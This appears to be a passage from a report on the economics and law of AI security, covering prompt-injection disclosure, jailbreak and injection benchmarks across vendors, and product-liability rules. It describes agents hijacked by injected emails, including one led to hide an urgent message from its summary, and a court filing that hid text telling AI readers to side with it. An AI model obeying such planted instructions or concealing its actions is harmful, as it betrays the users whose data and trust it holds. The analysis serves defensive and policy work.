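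Vendors can also point out that deployers share the responsibility. GitHub does not decide which passwords a customer leaves where an agent can read them, and the broker's vendor does not decide who may email the broker. If vendors paid for every loss caused by careless customers, they would have to charge careful customers more. But Meged tested the three coding agents on the vendors' own projects with the default settings, so the vendors could not blame a customer's configuration. If the companies that make the agents did not set them up safely, a broker with no security team is unlikely to do so.

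Both sides of this dispute largely agree about how the technology works. GitHub called Guan's finding a limitation of the design, and Guan told SecurityWeek that the injected text was "not a bug; it is context that the agent is designed to process". They disagree about what the vendor should do next. A vendor can accept that its model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions and still treat it as a flaw that the agent can access passwords when it does. Piao and colleagues similarly argue that a vendor should fix a leak of user data whether the cause was prompt injection or an old-fashioned database attack.

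On this view, a vendor can reasonably answer "by design" to a report that a model can be fooled, but not when fooling it gives a stranger someone else's data. The hard cases are those where the customer wanted the dangerous access, as with the broker's assistant. A researcher who reports the danger there is right, but the vendor's most useful response may be to warn the broker.

### What customers lose without an advisory

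That warning was missing in April. Many companies install a particular version of an agent and keep it for months so that an update does not unexpectedly break their systems, and attackers can find old versions as easily as new ones. Security staff rely on scanners, programs that compare the software a company uses with lists of known flaws. As The Next Web points out, a scanner will not flag a flaw that has no CVE number, and without an advisory the staff have nothing to track. Customers see a new paragraph in the documentation only if they reread it.

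The loss is smaller for a product like ChatGPT, which runs on the vendor's computers. When OpenAI fixed the flaw in ChatGPT, every user got the fix automatically. But customers may still want to know whether their data was exposed in the weeks before the fix, and a business that holds other people's records may need to check. Online services can have CVE numbers too, as the Microsoft 365 Copilot entry shows.

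When a flaw has no identifier, an application vendor that has built on the flawed agent may not learn of the problem unless the agent's maker tells it directly. A researcher who finds a flaw in a small vendor's product may also not know which provider's model the product uses, or which of the two companies could fix the flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either pass such reports on or name their suppliers and link to the suppliers' policies. Without public entries, outsiders also have a poor record of how often these flaws occur and how long they last, information the broker would need to estimate the chance of a theft.

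Vendors have some respectable reasons to hesitate before publishing a flaw. A CVE entry normally tells customers which version is safe, but if the weakness is in the model, there may be no safe version. If scanners flagged every release of every AI agent, staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. When only a partial fix exists, an advisory may also tell attackers about a method that still works. A less respectable reason is that publishing makes the vendor look less secure than its competitors, while the benefits go to its customers and to other companies that learn from the report.

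Vendors have already published identifiers for flaws of this kind, which weakens the technical objections. The Next Web mentions three CVE numbers for another Anthropic product, which connects AI models to code repositories, and Claude Code received one in 2026. An entry can name one product, the versions that gave a hijacked agent access to passwords, and the setting or update that removes that access, without covering prompt injection in general. Anthropic could have written such an entry in November 2025, when it withdrew a tool from its agent, without publishing the attack itself. SecurityWeek notes that the company has since hired a head of vulnerability disclosure.

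## Where is AI robustness well funded, and why there?

Some companies defend their AI systems against attackers year after year without waiting for an outsider to report a flaw. Banks do it to stop card fraud, email providers to stop spam, and the largest AI developers to keep their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The companies' own potential losses explain this well for banks but less well for AI developers.

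### Card fraud, spam and paying by face

When a thief pays with a stolen card, the cardholder usually gets the money back, and the bank or the shop bears the loss. Banks therefore use classifiers to score payments as they arrive and block the suspicious ones. Thieves respond by making smaller purchases or imitating the cardholder's habits, and banks retrain their classifiers on the latest fraud.

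A bank can also tell whether this work pays. Suppose it loses 0.1% of its $1 billion in annual card payments, or $1 million, to fraud. A better classifier that cuts this loss by a tenth saves the bank $100,000 a year, and its managers can see the saving in the number of disputed charges. The insurance broker's managers have no comparable measure, because they may never learn of a theft, let alone that a defence prevented one.

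Email providers are a less clear case, because users who fall for fraudulent emails lose their own money. But users see the spam that gets through, and they can complain or switch to another provider. Each time they click "report spam", they also give the provider a new example for training its filter. So a company may pay for robustness when its customers notice the failures, even if it doesn't bear the losses.

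Mistakes also do little harm in both businesses. A bank that is unsure about a payment can ask the cardholder to confirm it, and a spam filter can put a doubtful message in a junk folder. But the broker cannot recover 10,000 records once its assistant has sent them to a stranger.

Organizations that use face recognition have more reason to invest in robustness when they bear the losses from fraud, but that doesn't guarantee they will. A payment company that refunds its customers has a reason to buy cameras that measure depth, which a flat photograph will not fool. IntelliVision had less reason to worry, because a burglar who fooled its software would have robbed the household. The Chinese tax office had a lot to lose, since it used face recognition for its own work and preventing false invoices is part of its job, but it still relied on a system that fraudsters fooled with stolen photographs.

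### Safeguards against weapons and hacking

Biological misuse is one of the areas that AI developers defend most heavily, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The report covers models released up to October 2025. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and look for universal jailbreaks so that they can block them quickly. They do this even though most victims of a biological weapon would have no connection to the company whose chatbot helped to make it.

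AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological questions in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the first system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for the second, where they had to invent a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

This is a large improvement, but it is based on two systems, which AISI does not name. If they came from different companies, part of the difference may reflect each company's spending rather than industry progress. AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and seven hours is not long for a determined group. The safeguards mainly delay attackers, which AISI argues is useful because it gives governments and others time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available.

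Developers give up some sales and convenience for these safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the models it released in September, describes one model sold in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also set its cybersecurity filters with a wide margin and says they will continue to block some harmless work. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November, according to thezvi's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

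OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI encrypted its copies of the model, monitored how staff used it, and paused internal work that did not meet its new rules. It also paused a large training run, which it restarted on 28 August, and says it has strengthened its protections against hacking with every launch since February.

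### Why the developers paid

The immediate reason is that the companies' own policies required it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards needed at each level of danger, required protection for Astra even before release. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated policies like OpenAI's that year. A company that follows its policy cannot sell its best model until the safeguards are ready, so spending on them also brings in revenue.

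But companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them, so they must have other reasons for adopting them. One is the law, although Bengio and colleagues found that most of these measures were still voluntary. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that covers California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. Companies also learn from experience. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after difficult problems in a cybersecurity test led to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

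Reputation probably matters too. If terrorists used a chatbot to make a weapon, the public would learn which company built it, but if someone steals the broker's customer records through its assistant, few of the customers will hear which model the assistant used. Many people at these companies also believe the danger is real, and they might have paid for safeguards for that reason alone. The companies haven't published enough to separate these motives.

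### The same problem at rival companies

Comparing rival models is a better test of how much effort matters, because their makers face the same attacks at the same time. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI compared how well four leading models resisted jailbreaks on subjects such as chemical weapons and hacking. It collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques, combined them into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks per model, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026).

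| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI used only known techniques that other developers had already learned to stop, so xAI and Google could have stopped them too. This also means that the zeros for Fable 5 and Sol don't rule out a jailbreak by an attacker who invents a new method, as AISI's experts did.

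Public competitions have tested agents in a similar way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a 2025 contest in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, more than 62,000 of which succeeded. When the organisers reran a selection of the attacks, most models broke nearly every rule in the test within ten tries.

The next contest covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email made the agent mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini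 2.5 Pro.

About 3% of attempts succeeded overall in each contest. This doesn't mean that models failed to improve, because the scenarios differed and the second contest defined success more strictly. Attackers in the second contest could also see the whole conversation before writing their instructions, which real attackers rarely can. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, not a forecast of how often products will fail.

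### What the companies' own figures show

Gray Swan, the security company that ran both contests, turned some of the winning attacks into a benchmark that Anthropic and OpenAI now cite. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. The July figures are Anthropic's, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The September figures come from the two companies' system cards, and the December figures come from Gray Swan's new public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

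| Model | July 2026 | September 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.0% | 4.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | 27.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | – | 1.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 8.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | – | 9.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | – | – | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | – | – | 94.3% |

The columns are not comparable. Opus 5 and Sol both did worse in September than in July, after the set of attacks had changed. Even within September, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's filters against prompt injection, but tested rivals through their public services, which may have had extra protection. This would have favoured the rivals, so it probably does not explain Anthropic's lead.

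Anthropic's system card also reports a much weaker result for its best model, Fable 5.1. An automated attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded at least once in 31 of them. Against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model that had done worse than Opus 5 on the July benchmark, it succeeded in only 7. With Anthropic's filters on, the figures fell to 18 and 5. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on earlier Claude models, so it may have learned methods that work better on some later Claude models than on others.

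Rankings also depend on whether the attacker can hold a conversation with the model. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes how Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models from five companies with both single messages and longer conversations. The attack success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% with single messages to 73.3% in conversations, while the rate against Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. SC Media calls these attacks prompt injection, but many were closer to jailbreaks because the attacker was the user.

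Companies' reports used to be even harder to compare. When VentureBeat compared four companies' documents, Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 came from Gray Swan's tests and an in-house browser test, while OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 came from an internal test. OpenAI has since retired that test because its recent models did too well on it, and now reports results on Gray Swan's benchmark.

Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long, but thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that many of the report's scores are impossible to interpret and that Google compared Argon with whichever older model made it look better. The post still calls Argon's resistance to prompt injection "world class", which agrees with Gray Swan's result.

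Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to attack in the 2026 contest. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. By December, two Gemini 4 models were the hardest to attack in Gray Swan's tracker, and Anthropic's models were close behind.

Readers have some reason to be wary of Gray Swan, since it also does private testing for AI developers and designed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and fully controls the findings. Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection, which suggests the partnership did not soften that result.

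For the broker, these gaps matter more than the exact order. A vendor that builds its assistant on one of the weakest models could make it much harder to hijack by switching to a more robust one, without inventing a new defence. The switch might make the assistant more expensive or worse at some tasks, and the vendor would still need to limit what the assistant can do. But a vendor that stays with a weak model cannot claim that nothing better was available.

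### Effort or an easier problem?

Some of these defences may be well funded partly because the problems are easier and the money achieves more. AISI suggests that requests with few innocent uses may be easier to block, and hardly any ordinary customers need instructions for making a virus. Hacking is harder to deal with because people who repair software ask many of the same questions as people who attack it, which is why Anthropic's filters get in the way of harmless work. Prompt injection may be harder still, since ordinary emails are full of instructions.

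Companies working on the same problem face the same difficulty but still differ in robustness. AISI attributes these gaps mostly to how much effort and money each company puts into its defences. In AISI's data, differences in models' general ability account for only about 10% of the differences in their robustness. Dziemian and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship across 13 models, too few to rule out chance, and concluded that a model's family and training mattered more.

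Effort still has limits. In Gray Swan's tracker, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

Model extraction also fits poorly with the idea that firms defend what they would lose. Developers have a strong incentive to prevent it because they would lose their own property, but they can still lack a good defence. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI was able to query Anthropic's models millions of times.

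An AI company would lose little directly if someone used its model to make a biological weapon, yet its defences against this are strong. This doesn't fit the theory that companies defend most where they would lose most. Counting a damaged reputation or a delayed product launch as a loss would make the theory fit, but it would then fit almost any case. It still would not explain why xAI, which faces the same risk of bad publicity and much the same laws as OpenAI, had a model that FAR.AI could jailbreak for $58.

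Companies seem to pay for robustness when someone notices their failures and can trace them back to the company. Cardholders dispute fraudulent charges with their bank, and users see spam in their inboxes. AISI tests safeguards against biological misuse, and Gray Swan ranks models by name. By contrast, when an AI assistant leaks a broker's records, the customers may not know, and the broker may not know whether to blame the vendor or the model.

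Managers' beliefs matter as well, since some developers protected their models before anyone published a ranking. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". If it does, the models that did badly in 2026 should have much better successors within about a year. If xAI and Nvidia release new models that are just as easy to attack, publishing the results will not have been enough.

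## Who is liable when an AI product is attacked?

Courts can make a company pay for a security failure even if it faces no embarrassment from a public ranking. The theft of the insurance broker's records cost the broker $2 million and its 10,000 customers $6 million. The attacker owes the full $8 million, but the victims will probably never identify the attacker. The customers will therefore seek compensation from the broker, the broker from the vendor, and the vendor from the model provider.

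### The contracts

The broker's claim against the vendor starts with their contract. Software contracts commonly cap what the seller owes, often at a year's fees. If the broker pays $50 per employee per month, its fees are $120,000 a year, and under that cap it could recover at most 6% of its own loss.

A liability cap also weakens the vendor's reason to invest. Suppose the vendor has 100 customers like the broker and one round of spending protects them all, with the same formula and 20% risk as before. If a theft costs the vendor only the capped $120,000, it does best by spending about $390,000 in total. If customers' losses are counted too, the best amount is $3.9 million. The vendor would also lose some business after a theft, which narrows the gap.

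Model providers also protect themselves through their contracts. According to the newsletter secureagentics, Anthropic's commercial terms leave the customer to decide whether a model's output suits its purpose, and require the customer to indemnify Anthropic (cover its costs) if someone makes a claim over the customer's use of that output. OpenAI's terms are structured similarly. If the broker's customers sued the model provider directly, the vendor might therefore have to cover the provider's costs.

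There is a reasonable case for such terms. A provider that sells access by the token does not know whether a vendor is building a recipe app or an assistant with access to customer records. If it insured both, the recipe app's vendor would pay for the assistant's risk. Cloud companies call the resulting division of duties "shared responsibility". A bank can negotiate a different division, but a small buyer may not understand the one it has accepted. The newsletter describes a chief executive who wrongly assumed that the model provider would be liable if an agent went wrong.

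### The customers' claim against the broker

The customers have no contract with the vendor, so their most direct claim is against the broker. In the UK and the EU, data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The broker chose to connect the assistant to its database, so it is the controller. The vendor is at most a "processor", which handles data on the broker's behalf. The broker must report a serious breach to the regulator, and customers can claim compensation for financial losses and distress.

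A company cannot always escape liability by blaming the attacker. In 2023, in a case against Bulgaria's tax agency after hackers published data on millions of people, the EU's Court of Justice held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. It also held that a person's fear of future misuse could count as damage. A broker that had not taken the cheap step of requiring approval for messages to unknown addresses would find it hard to prove its security was appropriate.

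But few people will sue over $600, and some will never connect a fraud with the theft. If the broker pays for a quarter of its customers' losses on average, the amount it is best off spending on security rises from $100,000 to about $165,000, still well short of the $300,000 that is best for everyone.

This arrangement places the legal duty on a company that cannot retrain the model or rebuild the assistant. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, seems to recognise this problem in its January 2026 report on agents, which secureagentics quotes as saying that "placing governance responsibility on end users is unlikely to be workable in all cases". The report suggested that suppliers might eventually have to build in strong controls before selling an agent.

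### The new Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Anyone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. Under the directive's preamble, software is a product even if customers only use it online, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

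Under these rules, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability on the grounds that a third party, such as a hacker exploiting a security flaw, helped to cause the damage. It also cannot use a contract to exclude or cap what it owes the injured person.

But the directive covers only some losses, and only people can claim, not companies.

| What happens after an attacker hijacks an AI product | Does the directive cover the loss? |
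|---|---|
| The attacker copies the broker's customer records | No. The preamble distinguishes leaks from the destruction of data |
| A fraudster uses the records to take a customer's savings | No, because this is a purely financial loss |
| The assistant corrupts the broker's files | No, because the broker is a company |
| An assistant on a home computer deletes family photos | Yes, but only if recovering them costs something |
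| A home assistant turns off the heating and the pipes burst | Yes |
| A person suffers a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |

A freelancer who uses one laptop for both work and family could claim for damage to the laptop but not for the loss of files used even partly for work. The EU excluded those files to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

The directive, Europe's most important product liability reform in decades, would therefore not help the broker's customers, even if the broker and the vendor were both in Germany. They would still have their data protection claim, which the directive does not affect. The directive is more useful for claims over home assistants, robots and medical software, where a hijacked product can injure someone or destroy property.

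### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider security requirements that affect safety, the product's ability to learn after its sale, and any foreseeable use. A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that an assistant may follow hidden instructions would not be enough to protect its maker. But a claimant cannot prove a defect just by showing that a rival sells something better.

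It is unclear how this applies to prompt injection. A manufacturer could argue that no one is entitled to expect an assistant that is immune to prompt injection, because nobody knows how to build one. A claimant could reply that the public does not expect a stranger's email to be able to turn off the heating, and that the manufacturer could have required the owner's confirmation. The claimant's argument is better because requiring confirmation is a protection that already exists.

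The "development risk" defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. It should rarely help when an AI product is attacked. Specialists have discussed prompt injection for years, and the defence does not cover a defect that was discoverable but could not be fixed. The relevant knowledge is also the most advanced available, not what the manufacturer knew. A manufacturer might still use the defence after a truly new kind of attack, if the court defined the defect narrowly.

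Manufacturers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. A software company that still controls its product through updates cannot use this defense if the defect is in the software or results from a missing security update. But an owner who negligently fails to install an update may receive less compensation.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be difficult with a language model, so a court can presume part of the case, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it. It will presume that the product is defective if:

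- the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence that the court ordered it to disclose
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage

If the technology makes a defect, or its link to the damage, excessively difficult to prove, the claimant needs to show only that it is likely. Under the preamble, someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works to qualify for this lower standard of proof.

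### The model provider's share

Suppose a hijacked model in a home assistant causes the pipes to burst. The homeowner can claim the full amount from the assistant's maker or, if the model was defective, from the model provider. The provider can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the assistant's design. It would probably point out that the maker chose to let the assistant control the heating without asking.

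National law then governs the two companies' claims against each other, and their contract may well decide who bears the cost. The directive prevents a provider from using its terms to avoid liability to a homeowner, but it does not generally prevent the provider from shifting the cost to a small vendor. It allows a small software company to agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek the money back. This protects the smallest suppliers, which rarely train large models.

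### Different laws in different countries

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were late in passing them. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three member states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government had promised to meet the deadline. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

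The rules will also differ slightly between EU countries. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, chose to keep the development risk defence, while Finland's draft left it out. Denmark proposed making distributors liable too unless they could show they were not at fault, a change that could affect companies that resell AI products.

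Germany's law may be the most useful for finding out what went wrong. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can order disclosure from third parties as well as from the defendant. A homeowner who sued only the maker of the assistant might therefore obtain the model provider's test results. The provider could refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal would not create a presumption against the maker. If the parties do reveal secrets, the court can have an expert examine them and allow only the other side's lawyers to see them.

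The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so the old rules still cover assistants sold earlier. But a major update can count as a new product if it changes what the product does in a way its maker had not planned for and makes it more dangerous. Letting an existing assistant send emails might be such an update.

The UK may also start treating software and AI systems as products, as the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *First Sight Of Landmark Proposals To Reshape Product Liability* (2026), courts would consider a product's benefits as well as its risks. A company that had formally assessed both would have a good argument but could still lose, because its assessment might have rested on incomplete information. The Commission expects to make final recommendations in late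 2027.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

Two other EU laws set security standards in advance. One, the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), covers products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices. It governs how manufacturers build these products and how they handle vulnerabilities afterwards. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours, and inform affected users. The main security duties start in December 2027.

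The reporting duty would have applied to the flaws that Guan's team found in three coding agents only if attackers had been exploiting them. The act may also not cover the broker's assistant, because it covers online services mainly where a product needs them to work. An assistant that runs only in a web browser could fall outside the act.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, including through data poisoning and adversarial examples, with measures appropriate to the circumstances. Software that ranks job applicants is on the high-risk list, so its makers will have to address threats such as hidden text in CVs. An assistant that summarises email for a broker is probably not high-risk. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI that forms part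 of regulated products such as medical devices.

Breaking either law can lead to fines and can also help an injured person's claim, because courts presume a defect when a product violates a relevant safety rule. A third proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by careless use of AI, which might have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability. The European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, while reconsidering how much it regulated (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

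### Negligence in the United States

In the United States, the customers would probably accuse the broker or the vendor of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was on board. A person is careless for leaving out a precaution if

$$B < P \times L$$

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction.

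The approval rule for messages to unknown addresses costs the broker about $3,300 a year. If the risk of an $8 million loss is 20%, the rule cuts that risk by ten percentage points, which is worth $800,000, so leaving it out is plainly careless. By the same test, a broker that spent only $100,000 on other protection would also be careless, because spending another $200,000 would prevent $400,000 in expected losses. A court that could measure all the costs and risks would therefore push the broker towards the level of security that is best for everyone.

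Courts cannot measure how much security a firm should have had, since nobody knows the probability of an attack. They usually compare the firm with similar ones, which helps little if the whole industry under-invests in security.

The economic loss rule would be another obstacle for the customers. In many states, someone who has suffered only a financial loss cannot recover it through a negligence claim and has to rely on a contract instead, but the customers have no contract with the vendor. The rule prevents one mistake from creating an unlimited number of claims. States differ in how they apply it. In 2018 Pennsylvania's highest court allowed employees of the medical centre UPMC to sue it over stolen personal data, because an employer that collects such data has a duty to protect it.

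Customers whose records the attacker has not yet misused may be unable to bring a damages claim in federal court. These courts require a concrete injury, and the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a risk of future harm is not enough on its own.

### Product claims and regulators

Product liability in the United States has similar limits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a December 2025 ruling in a gambling case, *De Leon v. DraftKings*, which held that New York law requires a physical injury. It also covers *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida chatbot case in which the judge let design defect claims proceed without finally deciding whether a chatbot is a product. The parties then settled.

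*Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, making ten claims that include negligence and strict liability. In another lawsuit, a woman accuses xAI of letting its chatbot turn her photographs into sexually explicit images at users' request. She sued only xAI, not the unnamed people who wrote the prompts, according to Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies*. If she wins, victims of other attacks will be able to point to a court that held a developer responsible for what strangers did with its product. But xAI's users misused the chatbot openly, while the broker's attacker deceived the assistant.

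A vendor can also face claims over how customers use its product. In a discrimination case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, according to PYMNTS.

Regulators can act more freely than victims because they do not need to have lost anything. The FTC can act against false security claims, as it did against IntelliVision, and against unfair practices that cause substantial harm consumers cannot reasonably avoid. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, that the FTC's power over unfair practices covers poor data security. The broker's customers are a good example of consumers who could not reasonably avoid harm, since most of them did not know the assistant existed.

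State laws on advanced AI have limited relevance here because those in California, New York and Illinois regulate the largest developers and mostly concern severe risks. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The broker's case, at $8 million, is far below that level. The advocacy groups that sued five leading AI companies in November 2026 were also worried about catastrophe, and asked a California court to stop the companies from developing new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

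### Prompt injection in court

No court appears to have decided whether a vendor must compensate the victims of a prompt injection. According to Mondaq's *Prompt Injection Social Engineering Attacks On AI*, it is unclear whether failing to test for such attacks would be negligence, a product defect or a matter for future laws.

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut case from August 2026, a litigant hid a prompt injection in a court filing, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The hidden text instructed any AI model that read the filing to agree with it and help reverse the denial of an earlier motion. The ruling concerns the litigant's conduct, so it gives no guidance on what the maker of a hijacked product would owe.

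The attacker's liability is easier to establish, at least in principle. In 2023, Musser and colleagues saw no need to rewrite anti-hacking laws for attacks on AI. Companies may also have a trade secrets claim if someone uses prompt injection to extract confidential instructions. The law firm Kilpatrick notes that no court has settled whether prompt injection is a lawful way to study a product, but expects that courts would consider it improper. But these claims protect the vendor's own property, and they are of little use if nobody can identify the attacker.

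### Should sellers pay?

The argument for making sellers liable is that they can usually prevent the harm most cheaply. A vendor can add an approval step once for all its customers, while each customer would otherwise have to work out the danger alone, and the people whose data is in the database can do nothing. A seller that has to pay for thefts will also charge more to cover the risk, which gives buyers who do not need a dangerous feature a reason to choose a product without it. The United States government accepted part of this argument in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which proposed a law to stop powerful software companies from disclaiming all liability by contract, but Congress did not pass one.

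A separate choice is whether liability should depend on carelessness. If a theft happens even though the vendor took every precaution worth its cost, customers bear the loss under a negligence rule, while the vendor pays under strict liability. The preamble to the European Union's directive calls liability without fault the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly. But an AI product that resists attacks as well as anyone could reasonably expect may not count as defective, so in practice the two rules could often lead to the same result.

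The law sometimes holds people responsible for failing to guard against a crime they could foresee, and vendors now publish warnings about prompt injection, which suggests they can foresee it. Some object that the attacker is the wrongdoer, and that nobody expects a locksmith to compensate the victims of a burglary. This objection is more convincing for a seller that took sensible precautions than for one that let instructions in a stranger's email trigger access to a customer database.

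A harder problem is the lack of a settled standard of care. Any model will fail against a determined enough attacker, so a rule that sellers must prevent all attacks would expose them to liability on every sale. A rule that they must do what is "reasonable" would give them little guidance until courts have decided some cases. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, cited by PYMNTS, warns that conduct that seems careful today may look negligent once industry standards develop. Specialists at a July 2022 workshop, described by Musser and colleagues, were generally reluctant to propose sweeping legal changes, partly because they knew so little about attacks outside laboratories.

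Courts could start with questions they can judge, such as whether a hijacked agent could send out private records without anyone's approval. They are badly placed to decide whether a model was 2% or 8% too easy to fool. Legislators could also protect companies from liability if they meet a published list of requirements, provided the list names specific controls and someone keeps it up to date.

Liability could also hurt small firms, which cannot spread legal costs over millions of customers. Large companies might welcome strict rules for this reason. The EU addresses this problem only through the agreements that small software companies can make with larger manufacturers. It is more generous to open-source developers. People who share free software outside a business are exempt, and a company that builds the software into a commercial product is responsible for its defects. This is sensible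 because the company decides what the software can access, but the rule may be harder to apply when a large company gives away a model to attract customers for its other services.

The argument for liability is also weaker for small firms, because they may not be able to pay. Suppose the law made a vendor responsible for the whole $8 million, but the vendor had only $1 million and would go bankrupt after a theft. It could never lose more than $1 million, so under the earlier formula the best amount for it to spend on protecting the broker would be about $41,000 instead of $300,000. The customers would get back at most an eighth of their money. Liability would therefore give firms with few assets too little reason to prevent large losses.

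Compulsory insurance would deal with part of this, since insurers could pay victims and charge careless vendors more. When the German parliament passed its new law, it also asked the government to consider compulsory insurance or something similar for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, and to consider a privately funded compensation scheme. The request is not binding, according to A&O Shearman.

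## Which outside pressures have improved security?

Economists can calculate how a firm should respond when it has to pay for other people's losses. In a few industries, researchers have also studied how firms did respond after courts or regulators changed who paid. Most of this evidence comes from banking and data breach laws.

### Disputed cash withdrawals

In the early 1990s, bank customers in Britain and the United States sometimes found cash machine withdrawals on their statements that they had not made. An American, Dorothy Judd, had taken Citibank to court over several such withdrawals. Citibank argued that its systems could not be wrong, but the judge rejected this argument because it left Judd with a burden of proof she could not meet. American banks then had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless they could prove that the claim was an attempted fraud. British banks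 routinely told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had used the card.

Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) describes a British policeman whose bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception after he complained about six withdrawals. The trial revealed that the bank had nobody in charge of security and had not investigated another 150 to 200 disputed transactions. The court convicted the policeman, but he later won his appeal.

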